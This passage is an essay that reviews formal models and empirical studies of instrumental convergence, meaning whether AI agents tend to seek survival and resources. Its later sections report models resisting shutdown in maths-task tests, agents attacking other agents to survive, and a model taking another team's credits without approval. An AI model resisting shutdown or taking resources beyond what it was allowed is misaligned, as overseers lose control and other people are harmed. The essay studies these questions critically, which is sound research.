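Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the hypothesis is based on the wrong resource. Erasing a bit removes a little entropy, or disorder, from a computer's memory, and that entropy has to go somewhere else. If it goes into the background radiation, the energy required depends on the background's temperature. But it can go into any system whose entropy is below the maximum its energy allows. The gap is the system's negentropy, and one bit of negentropy can be used to erase one bit of memory at any temperature.

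Take two identical blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K. If they shared their heat, both would end at 250 K and their total entropy would rise by

C ln(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 0.45C

where C is the heat capacity of each block. A civilisation can instead run an engine on the temperature difference and use the work to erase bits, moving the bits' entropy into the blocks. It can continue until it has moved 0.45C. The temperature of the sky appears nowhere in this calculation, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting, and it may lose something if the blocks leak heat in the meantime.

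Today's universe is full of temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets. Bennett and colleagues find that waiting helps only after a civilisation has gained control of all the matter it can reach and used up the differences within it. Its store is then at a single temperature, and it can use only the difference between that temperature and the background's. Suppose the store is at 100 K and the background will fall from 50 K to 1 K. By their formula, a patient civilisation that waits for 1 K can erase about 300 times as many bits as a greedy one that starts at 50 K and keeps pace with the cooling.

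Even then, the civilisation has an alternative to sleeping. It can build an insulated container, trap some of today's background radiation inside, and put its entropy there. Because it controls the container, it can later reverse the process and recover what it would have gained by waiting. It can repeat this as long as it can find more matter to build with. The cooling of the universe therefore gives it an extra reason to acquire as much matter as possible, including cold, inert matter with no other use.

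The objection seems right about the present universe, though Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of cosmology and that some of the omissions could undermine both sides. The objection does not justify computing as fast as possible, because each operation uses less negentropy if the computer takes longer over it, as Hanson explains in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*. A civilisation that wants to save resources should therefore start soon but run slowly. It would also need to stay active enough to notice an attack.

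A civilisation can also find colder surroundings without waiting. Garrett calculates that an object 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is would settle at about 12 K. But cold surfaces radiate heat very poorly. Radiating one watt takes about a thousandth of a square metre of radiator at 300 K and 425 square metres at 12 K. A computer far from its star therefore gets more computation from each joule but less from each kilogram of material than a hot one close in, so which is more efficient depends on whether the builder is shorter of energy or of matter.

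## Mathematical models of how many goals favour survival and resources

The claim that survival or resources help with most goals depends on how goals are counted. A simple tally doesn't work, because infinitely many possible goals favour staying in existence and infinitely many favour ending it. This follows from a proof by the philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible goals favour each one.

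A claim about most goals needs a measure, a rule for how much weight each set of goals gets. The idea of a goal doesn't supply one, so whoever builds the model has to choose it. The same problem arises with whole numbers. In the usual order, every second number is even, but in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, only every third number is, even though both lists contain the same numbers.

### Taking from a region one doesn't care about

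In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out conditions under which an agent will take resources. They prove the result for every goal that meets those conditions, without using a measure over goals.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and divides a pool of resources among them. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Actions may use resources up or produce new ones, and anything the agent leaves in the pool carries over to the next step. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states:

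U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. It can then have only instrumental reasons for acting there.

Some actions yield more resources than they use. Building solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels later produce more than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that can take such an action in a region it is indifferent to, using resources it can spare. They prove that if the resources gained would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This is because what happens to the region itself doesn't affect the agent's utility, so some strategy that uses the gained resources elsewhere beats every strategy that takes nothing from the region.

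The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region. If the best and worst states of the region differ in value by Δ, the agent still takes resources from it whenever using them elsewhere gains it more than Δ.

They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may value 1s in some rows more than in others. Suppose its home row is 0000 and a neighbouring row is 1010. Each 1 at home is worth one unit of utility.

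If the agent used only its home row, it would burn two bits to flip the other two, for a utility of 2. If it is indifferent to the neighbouring row, it burns all four bits there and flips all four at home, for a utility of 4. If each 1 in the neighbouring row is worth 0.6 to it, it does best to spare the two 1s there and burn the two 0s. It then burns one bit at home and flips the remaining three, for a utility of 3 + 1.2 = 4.2. Whether or not it values the 1s in the neighbouring row, the agent burns bits there, which would disappoint anyone living in that row who wanted it left alone.

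The agent leaves a region alone if taking resources from it would use up more than the agent gains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would protect the Earth from a powerful machine. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. Much more energy exists elsewhere, but that wouldn't protect the Earth either, since the machine could take both. The agent in the model would use up more resources taking from neighbours who could fight back, and it trades with others only while it gains more from trade than from force.

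This result concerns acquiring resources rather than preserving them. Only final states have value in the model, so resources left in the pool at the end are worth nothing, and the agent saves only what it expects to use later. Survival plays little part in the model because the agent is outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing death with a rule that the agent has no effective actions in certain states, which they acknowledge is crude.

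They conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to collect resources in this way. But their theorems don't establish how many goals meet the conditions. That depends on how many goals are nearly indifferent to any given region, which they don't try to measure.

### Shuffling the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count goals using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, the reward the agent collects when it visits that state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy improves on.

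Turner and colleagues count goals by taking a reward function and rearranging its rewards among the states. With three states and rewards of 5, 1 and 0, there are six arrangements. They call one action optimal for "most" goals, compared with another, if at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the other, whatever the starting rewards.

The proofs rely mainly on symmetry. Suppose a larger branch includes a copy of every option on a smaller one. If an arrangement of rewards favours the smaller branch, swapping the rewards between its states and their copies produces an arrangement that favours the larger branch. At least as many arrangements therefore favour the larger branch as the smaller one, and more do if the larger branch has additional worthwhile options.

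In a simple example, an agent can turn left and shut down permanently, or turn right to a junction, from which it can go to a workshop, a library or a garden and stay there for ever. Each goal assigns every state a reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A perfectly patient agent ignores the single step at the junction and cares only about where it ends up, so it turns left only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four final states. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal for one goal in four.

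A less patient agent gives some weight to the junction. Let s be the reward for shutdown, j the reward at the junction and m the best of the three rewards beyond it. After rescaling, turning left is worth s and turning right is worth

(1 − γ)j + γm

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then j averages 1/2 and m averages 3/4. The chance that s is higher than a given number x is 1 − x, so the probability that shutdown is optimal is

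1 − [(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4] = 1/2 − γ/4

An agent that looks only one step ahead chooses shutdown half the time. The proportion falls to 37.5% when the discount factor γ is 0.5 and to 27.5% when γ is 0.9. In this model, then, the agents that avoid shutdown are mainly those that care about the long run, as expected from the earlier argument for survival.

Turner and colleagues also give an example based on the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Their version keeps the rules of movement but replaces the score with arbitrary rewards. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of lasting possibilities open. For most reward functions, a patient player therefore does best by staying alive, though few of these functions resemble the real score.

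The same theorem applies to any single lasting state, not just shutdown. For most goals, it is also optimal for a robot not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. In the fork example, the library, like shutdown, is best for only one goal in four. Survival is optimal for most goals because a survivor can still choose among several outcomes.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over goals. With evenly spread rewards, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the junction 3/4. Gaining power is usually optimal in such cases, but they also describe an environment where it usually isn't. One route there leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals. A state's average can be higher because it is much better for some goals, even if the other state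 is slightly better for most.

The theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many other decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. The original paper conjectures that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that the claim that agents would avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that they would seek control over humanity, and that the paper gives little argument for getting from the first to the second.

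### Drawing goals at random

Gallow draws goals at random and asks which choices they favour. A goal assigns a number to each possible world, or way that everything might turn out. The numbers for different worlds are independent and have the same average, and each is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that average. In a single choice between two actions, each action is then equally likely to be the better one, even if one keeps the agent alive and the other does not.

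With three or more actions, a bias appears towards those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, so it is less often extreme than the utility of a certain outcome. Suppose one action leads to a known world, and each of two others is a coin toss between two further worlds. If the worlds' utilities are drawn from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), the certain action is best 36.6% of the time and each coin toss 31.7%. The certain action is also more likely than either coin toss to be the worst.

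Gallow sees no reason why this bias should favour survival. A new and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by surviving. Improving its own mind may do so too, since it can't easily foresee what it will choose afterwards.

Gallow finds two more biases when choices come in sequence. Suppose an agent sees one prize a day for five days, and the game ends when it takes one. It takes the first prize only if that is the best of the five, so it waits four times out of five. The fork example has the same structure, with shutdown as the first prize and the workshop, library and garden as later ones, so his method would also make shutdown best for one goal in four. But he attributes the result to a preference for keeping later choices open, and uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this differs from a preference for survival.

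In his game, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, which kills it one time in six. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game lasts at most five rounds, there are six possible plans, and only one takes the safe option in the first round. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the plans would pull the trigger in the first round five times out of six.

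The game is unusual because the safe option leaves the agent alive with nothing more to decide. More often, survivors are the ones who go on making choices, so a bias towards later choices should usually favour survival too. Gallow would presumably reply that this assumes something about which decisions agents face. He assigns probabilities to goals but not to decisions, because he knows of no natural way to do the latter. His result therefore shows that the bias towards survival is not present in every decision, but leaves open how often it appears.

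The other bias is towards keeping one's goals. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, and would certainly choose a if it changed its goal now. Gallow lets the agent care about whether its goal changes, so getting a with the old goal, b with the old goal and a with the new goal are three different worlds. Keeping the goal lets the agent choose the better of the first two, while changing it leads to the third. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping the goal is better two times in three. This is a claim about frequency, so it is compatible with the argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals.

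Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about how goals are distributed. A goal assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each of a finite set of outcomes. The assumptions are that swapping utilities among outcomes gives an equally likely goal, that no range of goals has zero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes. The utilities needn't be independent of one another.

He compares situations by the lotteries they make available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. A dead agent has only one lottery, given by what will happen without it. A living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also get others. Survival is therefore at least as good as death for every goal and better for some, so an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose survival. If the living agent can also shift the probabilities a little in every direction,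 survival is strictly better for every goal that isn't indifferent among all outcomes. Such an agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to stay alive.

Resources are useful in the same way if they make an agent better at achieving any goal. Tarsney says this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. He can still compare the options in some of these cases by ignoring which outcomes are involved. If relabelling the outcomes would make one set contain the other with room to spare on every side, an agent with a random goal is more likely, though not certain, to choose the larger set.

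### What counts as one outcome

The models disagree about survival more than about anything else.

| | What a goal gives value to | How the goals are weighted | Survival | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Final state of each region | No weighting | Barely modelled | Taken when the gain exceeds the cost |
| Turner and colleagues | Each state the agent visits | Equal count of rearranged rewards | Favoured when survivors have more lasting outcomes | Conjecture only |
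| Gallow | Whole worlds, including the agent's own choices | Independent random draws | No general bias | No general bias |
| Tarsney | Final outcomes | Any symmetric distribution that excludes no range of goals | Favoured if a survivor could reproduce the results of its death | Favoured if they help with any goal |

Tarsney's argument depends on the outcomes being the same whether the agent dies or survives and does nothing. Gallow counts these as different worlds, because one contains a living agent and the other doesn't, and a randomly drawn goal may give them very different values. He points out in defence that real agents can care about what they do as well as what results. For example, an agent that wants to calculate pi might not want to interrupt its work to take over the world.

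Both approaches are reasonable, but they answer different questions. A prediction of what an agent will choose should allow for the possibility that it wants to be dead, as Gallow does. Tarsney's comparison is better suited to asking whether survival is useful as a means, because it comes closer to setting aside any value the agent places on being alive or dead in itself.

The count in the fork example depends just as much on how many states each option contains. If the workshop, library and garden were a single outcome called "still running", shutdown would be optimal for half of all goals instead of a quarter. Thorstad makes the opposite change by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten states, the state with the highest reward would be in Dreamland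 for ten goals in thirteen, and most patient agents would choose to enter it.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by telling agents about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then, he argues, defenders can't infer much from shutdown being a single state, since replacing it with many similar states should make no difference.

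The second reply seems better, and it can preserve part of the argument by counting outcomes separately only where goals are likely to distinguish them. An agent that wants something in the outside world would find ten ways of counting sheep equally useless, but it could value a finished bridge and a finished book differently. Counting this way favours survival again, but that conclusion depends on what goals tend to be about, which symmetry alone can't establish.

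### Which goals are likely

Even when the list of outcomes is settled, the result can depend on how goals are weighted. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals, unless one knows more about how the goals arise. In a ten-outcome version of his example, an agent must choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a probability of 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. The expected utility of each ability depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

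| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Which ability gives more power therefore depends on the population of agents. Tarsney adds that this matters less when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such an agent could get nearly everything it wanted, whether it was easy or hard to please. He thinks the theorem may predict little where many agents hold one another in check and seeking power is risky.

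Thorstad objects to weighting all rearrangements equally because they may not be goals an agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean he nearly had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that rank a crime first, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects the same to be true of a capable agent that has learned reasonably good values.

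Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against using the count of goals to predict how trained systems will behave. It is weaker against the claim that survival is useful, since a kind person also needs to be alive to help others.

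In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid choosing a measure. Clark considers an agent that treats its goal as settled, needs time to achieve it and sees no benefit in human correction. Whatever the goal is, the agent can expect to achieve less of it if people can override the agent. Clark acknowledges that this argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so isn't a prediction. The argument also covers only goals and agents that meet the conditions. As with Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button, finding out how common such agents are still requires a measure.

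### Where the agents part

All these results describe what an agent will do, or gain, given the goal it already has. In the fork example, three agents whose favourite outcomes are the workshop, the library and the garden all turn right. They agree on going to the junction because each can reach its favourite outcome from there, and after that they head to different places. Turner and colleagues' measure of power is an average over all the goals they consider, and none of the three agents is trying to maximise it.

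Gallow and Tarsney choose goals at random in a way that can't supply a common end either. For every goal that ranks a world with the agent alive above one with it dead, an equally likely goal ranks them the opposite way. Tarsney makes a similar point about power, suggesting that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences should think the agent as likely to be averse to seeking power for its own sake as attracted to it. So even if all real agents valued survival for its own sake, these models would not show it.

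## Whether agents pursue what would be useful to them

Bostrom's thesis moves from what would be useful to agents to what they will probably pursue. Thorstad separates three claims that this reasoning tends to run together:

- Goal Realization: some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
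- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he pursues it to some degree, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Few people go as far as robbing banks, and fewer still want to rule the world.

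Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank because it has only one goal, whereas Thorstad has several to weigh.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would help with nearly any goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to act only if the action promotes one of its goals. The natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely, but this definition has to specify the alternative to which the action is compared.

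Comparing the goal's probability before and after the action gives strange results. Sharadin imagines Artie, an academic who has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. Artie is conscientious, so there is an 88% chance he will publish regularly, a 10% chance he will publish sporadically and a 2% chance he will never publish. This makes his overall chance of tenure about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75%, so by this definition it would work against his goal, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

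Sharadin's solution is to compare one action with another. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if

P(goal | A) > P(goal | B)

Publishing sporadically therefore promotes tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

The same test makes the argument about resources less alarming. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes nearly any goal better than acquiring none, but agents will rarely have to choose between the two. For many goals, an extreme amount is no more useful than a moderate one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

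One could object that some goals are open-ended, since a machine that calculates digits of pi could always use more hardware. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He also distinguishes having resources from trying to get them. He would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them. Acquiring vast resources is difficult, and an agent that tries and fails could end up worse off than if it had aimed lower.

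Sharadin also considers a definition on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand, counting another grain promotes its goal, but acquiring a warehouse full of computers doesn't. On its own, this definition seems too strict, because it would mean that buying a ticket doesn't promote the goal of taking a trip. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually accept that an action can also promote a goal by making it more likely to be achieved.

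The objection has less force against self-preservation, because an agent facing shutdown often has only two outcomes to compare, continuing and stopping. But how much protection it should seek is still a question of degree, since two backups may protect it almost as well as a thousand.

### Capability and dominant goals

The best reply to Sharadin's point about difficulty is that a more capable agent is less likely to fail. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of achieving its goal with moderate resources and a 99% chance with extreme ones. If it tries to get extreme resources and fails, its chance drops to 20%. Let p be the probability that the attempt works. Trying is then better when

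0.99p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.9

which requires p to be above about 0.89. An agent with even odds should settle for moderate resources, while one that is almost sure to succeed should try for more. This fits Tarsney's conclusion that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Greater capability doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because his bank robbery example already assumes that he would get away with it. For an agent to pursue what would be useful to it, one of its goals has to outweigh the others. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. The agent might care far too little about the harm of taking power from people. Or it might care about that harm, but value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

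Suppose an agent values the harm at −200 and each paperclip at 1. It would refuse to do the harm for 100 paperclips but would do it for 201. If the total value of paperclips instead levelled off at 150, no number of them would be enough. A more capable agent could make more paperclips. An agent might therefore behave well for years and then meet an opportunity large enough to change its choice.

Thorstad accepts that trained systems can learn the wrong goals. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he expects broad training to make such mistakes rarer, and none of the known examples is as extreme as rapid swamping. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it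 rejected the idea and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence about what a model will do when a forbidden step would let it finish a task.

### When a shortcut would help

Developers train language models to continue text, and then usually to follow instructions and solve problems. With access to software tools, the models can act as agents. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could make these agents hard to control. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. The rating isn't an estimate of how likely the behaviour is. They found no strong grounds in any of the studies for expecting the same results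 in real use, and the studies covered only models from mid-2025 or earlier.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training, on the same 76 written scenarios. The scenarios concerned evading shutdown, self-copying, hacking and several forms of deception. Another model judged whether each response contained reasoning in favour of such behaviour.

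| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

This reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. If learning to achieve goals steadily made models favour survival and power, the rate should have kept rising. But solving a maths problem seldom requires an agent to last long or gather resources, so the training did little to reward either.

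The rise is also less certain than the fall. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so if training changed how long the model reasoned, it could have changed how much of an answer the judges saw.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured what models did rather than what they wrote, and varied how useful a shortcut was. They gave ten models seven computer tasks that a remote assistant might do, such as keeping a team's cloud services within budget or submitting an analysis before its machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rate varied greatly between conditions, which had 210 runs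 each.

| Shortcut | Official route | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | Open | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | Open | 0.5% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the shortcut helped, so they are fairly direct evidence that usefulness affects what models do. Telling the models that success was critical didn't change the rate. But even when the shortcut was the only way to finish, the models declined it more than four times out of five.

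In one of the blocked runs, a team's account was still 500 credits short after the official remedies. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without the finance department's approval. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. The two models made different choices although the credits were equally useful to both, which makes this a very small version of Thorstad's bank example.

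Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, although that would be unsurprising even if the true rate were between 1% and 2%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues later reviewed the 86 cases with the help of other models, and the evidence supported classifying 83 as shortcuts taken for the sake of the task. In 69 of those, the model had opened a document describing the rules before it acted. This suggests that access to the right rule often doesn't prevent a shortcut, though opening a document doesn't prove that a model understood it.

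The experiment only partly supports Goal Pursuit. Some of the shortcuts, such as using another account to submit a job, aren't standard examples of instrumental convergence. Each shortcut was useful for one assigned task, so the experiment doesn't show that models with very different final goals would all pursue the same means.

### Shutdown tests

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested self-preservation more directly. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

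Clearer instructions reduced these rates. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction added that it should shut down even if this interrupted its work, and 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), who worked on a similar test at Google DeepMind, clarified the instructions further. Thorstad reports that this eliminated resistance to shutdown in the three leading models they tested. The models still complied when the instructions also warned that they would be wiped and replaced, and in another version where the shutdown came only after they had finished the problems.

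Thorstad concludes that the shutdown tests give little support to fears of catastrophe. The tests used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. His conclusion seems right, but the original resistance rates for o3 and GPT-5 still matter because people often give instructions that leave priorities unclear.

One would also expect clearer instructions to have this effect if the agent had more than one goal, like the chess robot that wanted to respect people's wishes as well.

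### Surviving, finishing the task or imitating people

A model could resist shutdown because it wants to finish its task, because it values its own survival, or because it imitates text in which people try to stay alive. The chess robot would resist for the first reason, so evidence of that motive supports the argument for instrumental convergence, even though it counts against a survival instinct.

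*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), which reviews experiments by three research groups, likewise concludes that apparent self-preservation can be a side effect of pursuing ordinary goals. It mentions a suggestion from Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown tests, that reinforcement learning on maths and coding might partly explain the behaviour. The OLMo-3 results fit that suggestion early in training but not at the end.

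The explanations predict different results if researchers change one feature of a test at a time.

| Change to the test | If the model wants to finish the task | If it values survival for its own sake | If it imitates human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Stops resisting | Still resists | Depends on how similar stories usually go |
| Another system will finish the task equally well | Stops resisting | Still resists | Depends on how similar stories usually go |
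| The wording is less dramatic but the consequences are the same | Little change | Little change | May change a lot |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version with the later shutdown is the kind of test described in the first row, and its result favours task completion as the explanation. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival that instructions can override. To detect one, researchers would need to give the agent a choice in which neither the task nor the instructions favoured either option.

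There is separate evidence that imitation can produce talk of self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from short example exchanges to argue for their own continued operation. In each of 36 new test scenarios, another model talked with them for up to eight turns and a judge scored the conversation. In one example, the judge gave a score of 8 out of 10 for clear arguments in favour of continuing to operate, although the model neither refused to shut down nor deceived anyone.

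The example answers mentioned practical losses, such as unfinished work and knowledge built up with a user. A model trained on these answers could repeat the instrumental argument for survival without having worked it out from any goal. A model's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of why it acts.

Models also sometimes act to protect other models. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of this "peer preservation". The researchers suggest that models may be reproducing a human tendency to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A model's wish for its own survival wouldn't easily explain the behaviour unless the other model was useful to it.

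The wording of a test can suggest the answer. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) prompts a model for the "superficial" thoughts it would show users and the "inner" thoughts that nobody else will know. A model trained on many stories about scheming machines could easily treat this as a cue to play one, in which case a selfish answer would reflect those stories more than the model's goals.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used less suggestive instructions. Their models controlled agents on a grid that died when they ran out of energy, and the prompts didn't give survival as a goal. In one experiment, two agents had little energy left and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%, while the two Claude models never attacked. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's rate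 fell to 16.7% but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed the same.

GPT-4o's sensitivity to the word "game" suggests imitation, though an agent might also reasonably think that attacking matters less in a game. The rates are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only about six trials for each model and prompt. If so, a single trial would change a rate by nearly 17 percentage points.

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from across a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o complied in 33.3% of trials, compared with 100% when the route was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret refusal as putting survival before the task. But an agent that dies on the way doesn't fetch the treasure. The models that always complied got only about half as far through the poison as they did on the safe route, so even an agent that cared only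 about the treasure would have had little reason to set out.

### Evidence on saving resources

Experiments on self-preservation are much more common than experiments on thrift. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, moving used two units of energy and staying still used one. When agents had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, those run by GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed still, while those run by GPT-4o kept exploring. Staying still may have been thrift, or the agents may have had nothing else to do. Nobody had given them a goal, so there is no way to tell how much of the exploring was waste.

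A clearer sign of saving came from a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini agents could use 150 units of energy to reproduce. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, but a substantial minority built up larger reserves first. A reserve would protect an agent against later shortages, though the experiment doesn't establish that the agents saved for this reason.

The obvious resource for a language model to economise on is computation. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step takes computing time. Suppose another thousand tokens would raise its chance of a correct answer from 90% to 91%. If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and ignores length, continuing raises the reward by 0.01 on average. If training also subtracts 0.02 for every thousand tokens, the model gets a higher average reward by stopping.

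Shorter reasoning after training of the second kind would show that the penalty had worked, but not that the model was saving computation for a better use. To test for that, researchers could give a model a fixed allowance of computation for several problems, with no reward for brevity, and check whether it used less on the easy ones to leave more for the hard ones. None of the experiments on self-preservation measured this. In the cloud budget task from *Instrumental Choices*, models did adjust a team's services to deal with a shortage of credits, but the official procedure required this.

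### Managing instrumental goals

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains instrumental goals through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Bricks and beams, for example, are necessary only if there is to be a house. On this account, AI systems are artefacts whose ends come from the people who design, train and use them. A long task may require an AI system to acquire more resources when they are scarce, even if no designer asked for that.

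Some behaviour that looks instrumental may instead come from chance combinations of training, user requests and surroundings. Fourie compares this to someone who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet a man who owes him money. Fourie argues that in either case developers cannot remove instrumental goals as they would a software bug. Instead, he argues, developers should manage these goals by choosing a system's ends carefully, limiting what it can do, and perhaps making it plan less far ahead.

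The results from *Instrumental Choices* fit this account fairly well. Models took shortcuts most often when the official route was blocked, making a shortcut necessary. In a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 such runs. Reminding the models of the rules reduced this to 4, as did giving them an official way to report that the task was stuck. The reporting option made the shortcut unnecessary by changing what counted as an acceptable result.

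But agents don't always take the means a task requires, as when GPT-5.5 left the budget short. How often instrumental goals appear therefore depends on what else an agent cares about, and developers may be able to reduce them further than the comparison with bricks and beams suggests.

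## How selection favours agents that persist

Agents can also come to protect themselves without working out that survival serves their goals. Suppose one kind of agent has a 1% chance of ending in each period and another kind has a 10% chance, perhaps because the first happens to keep away from cliffs. After n periods, the expected fractions left are

0.99ⁿ and 0.9ⁿ

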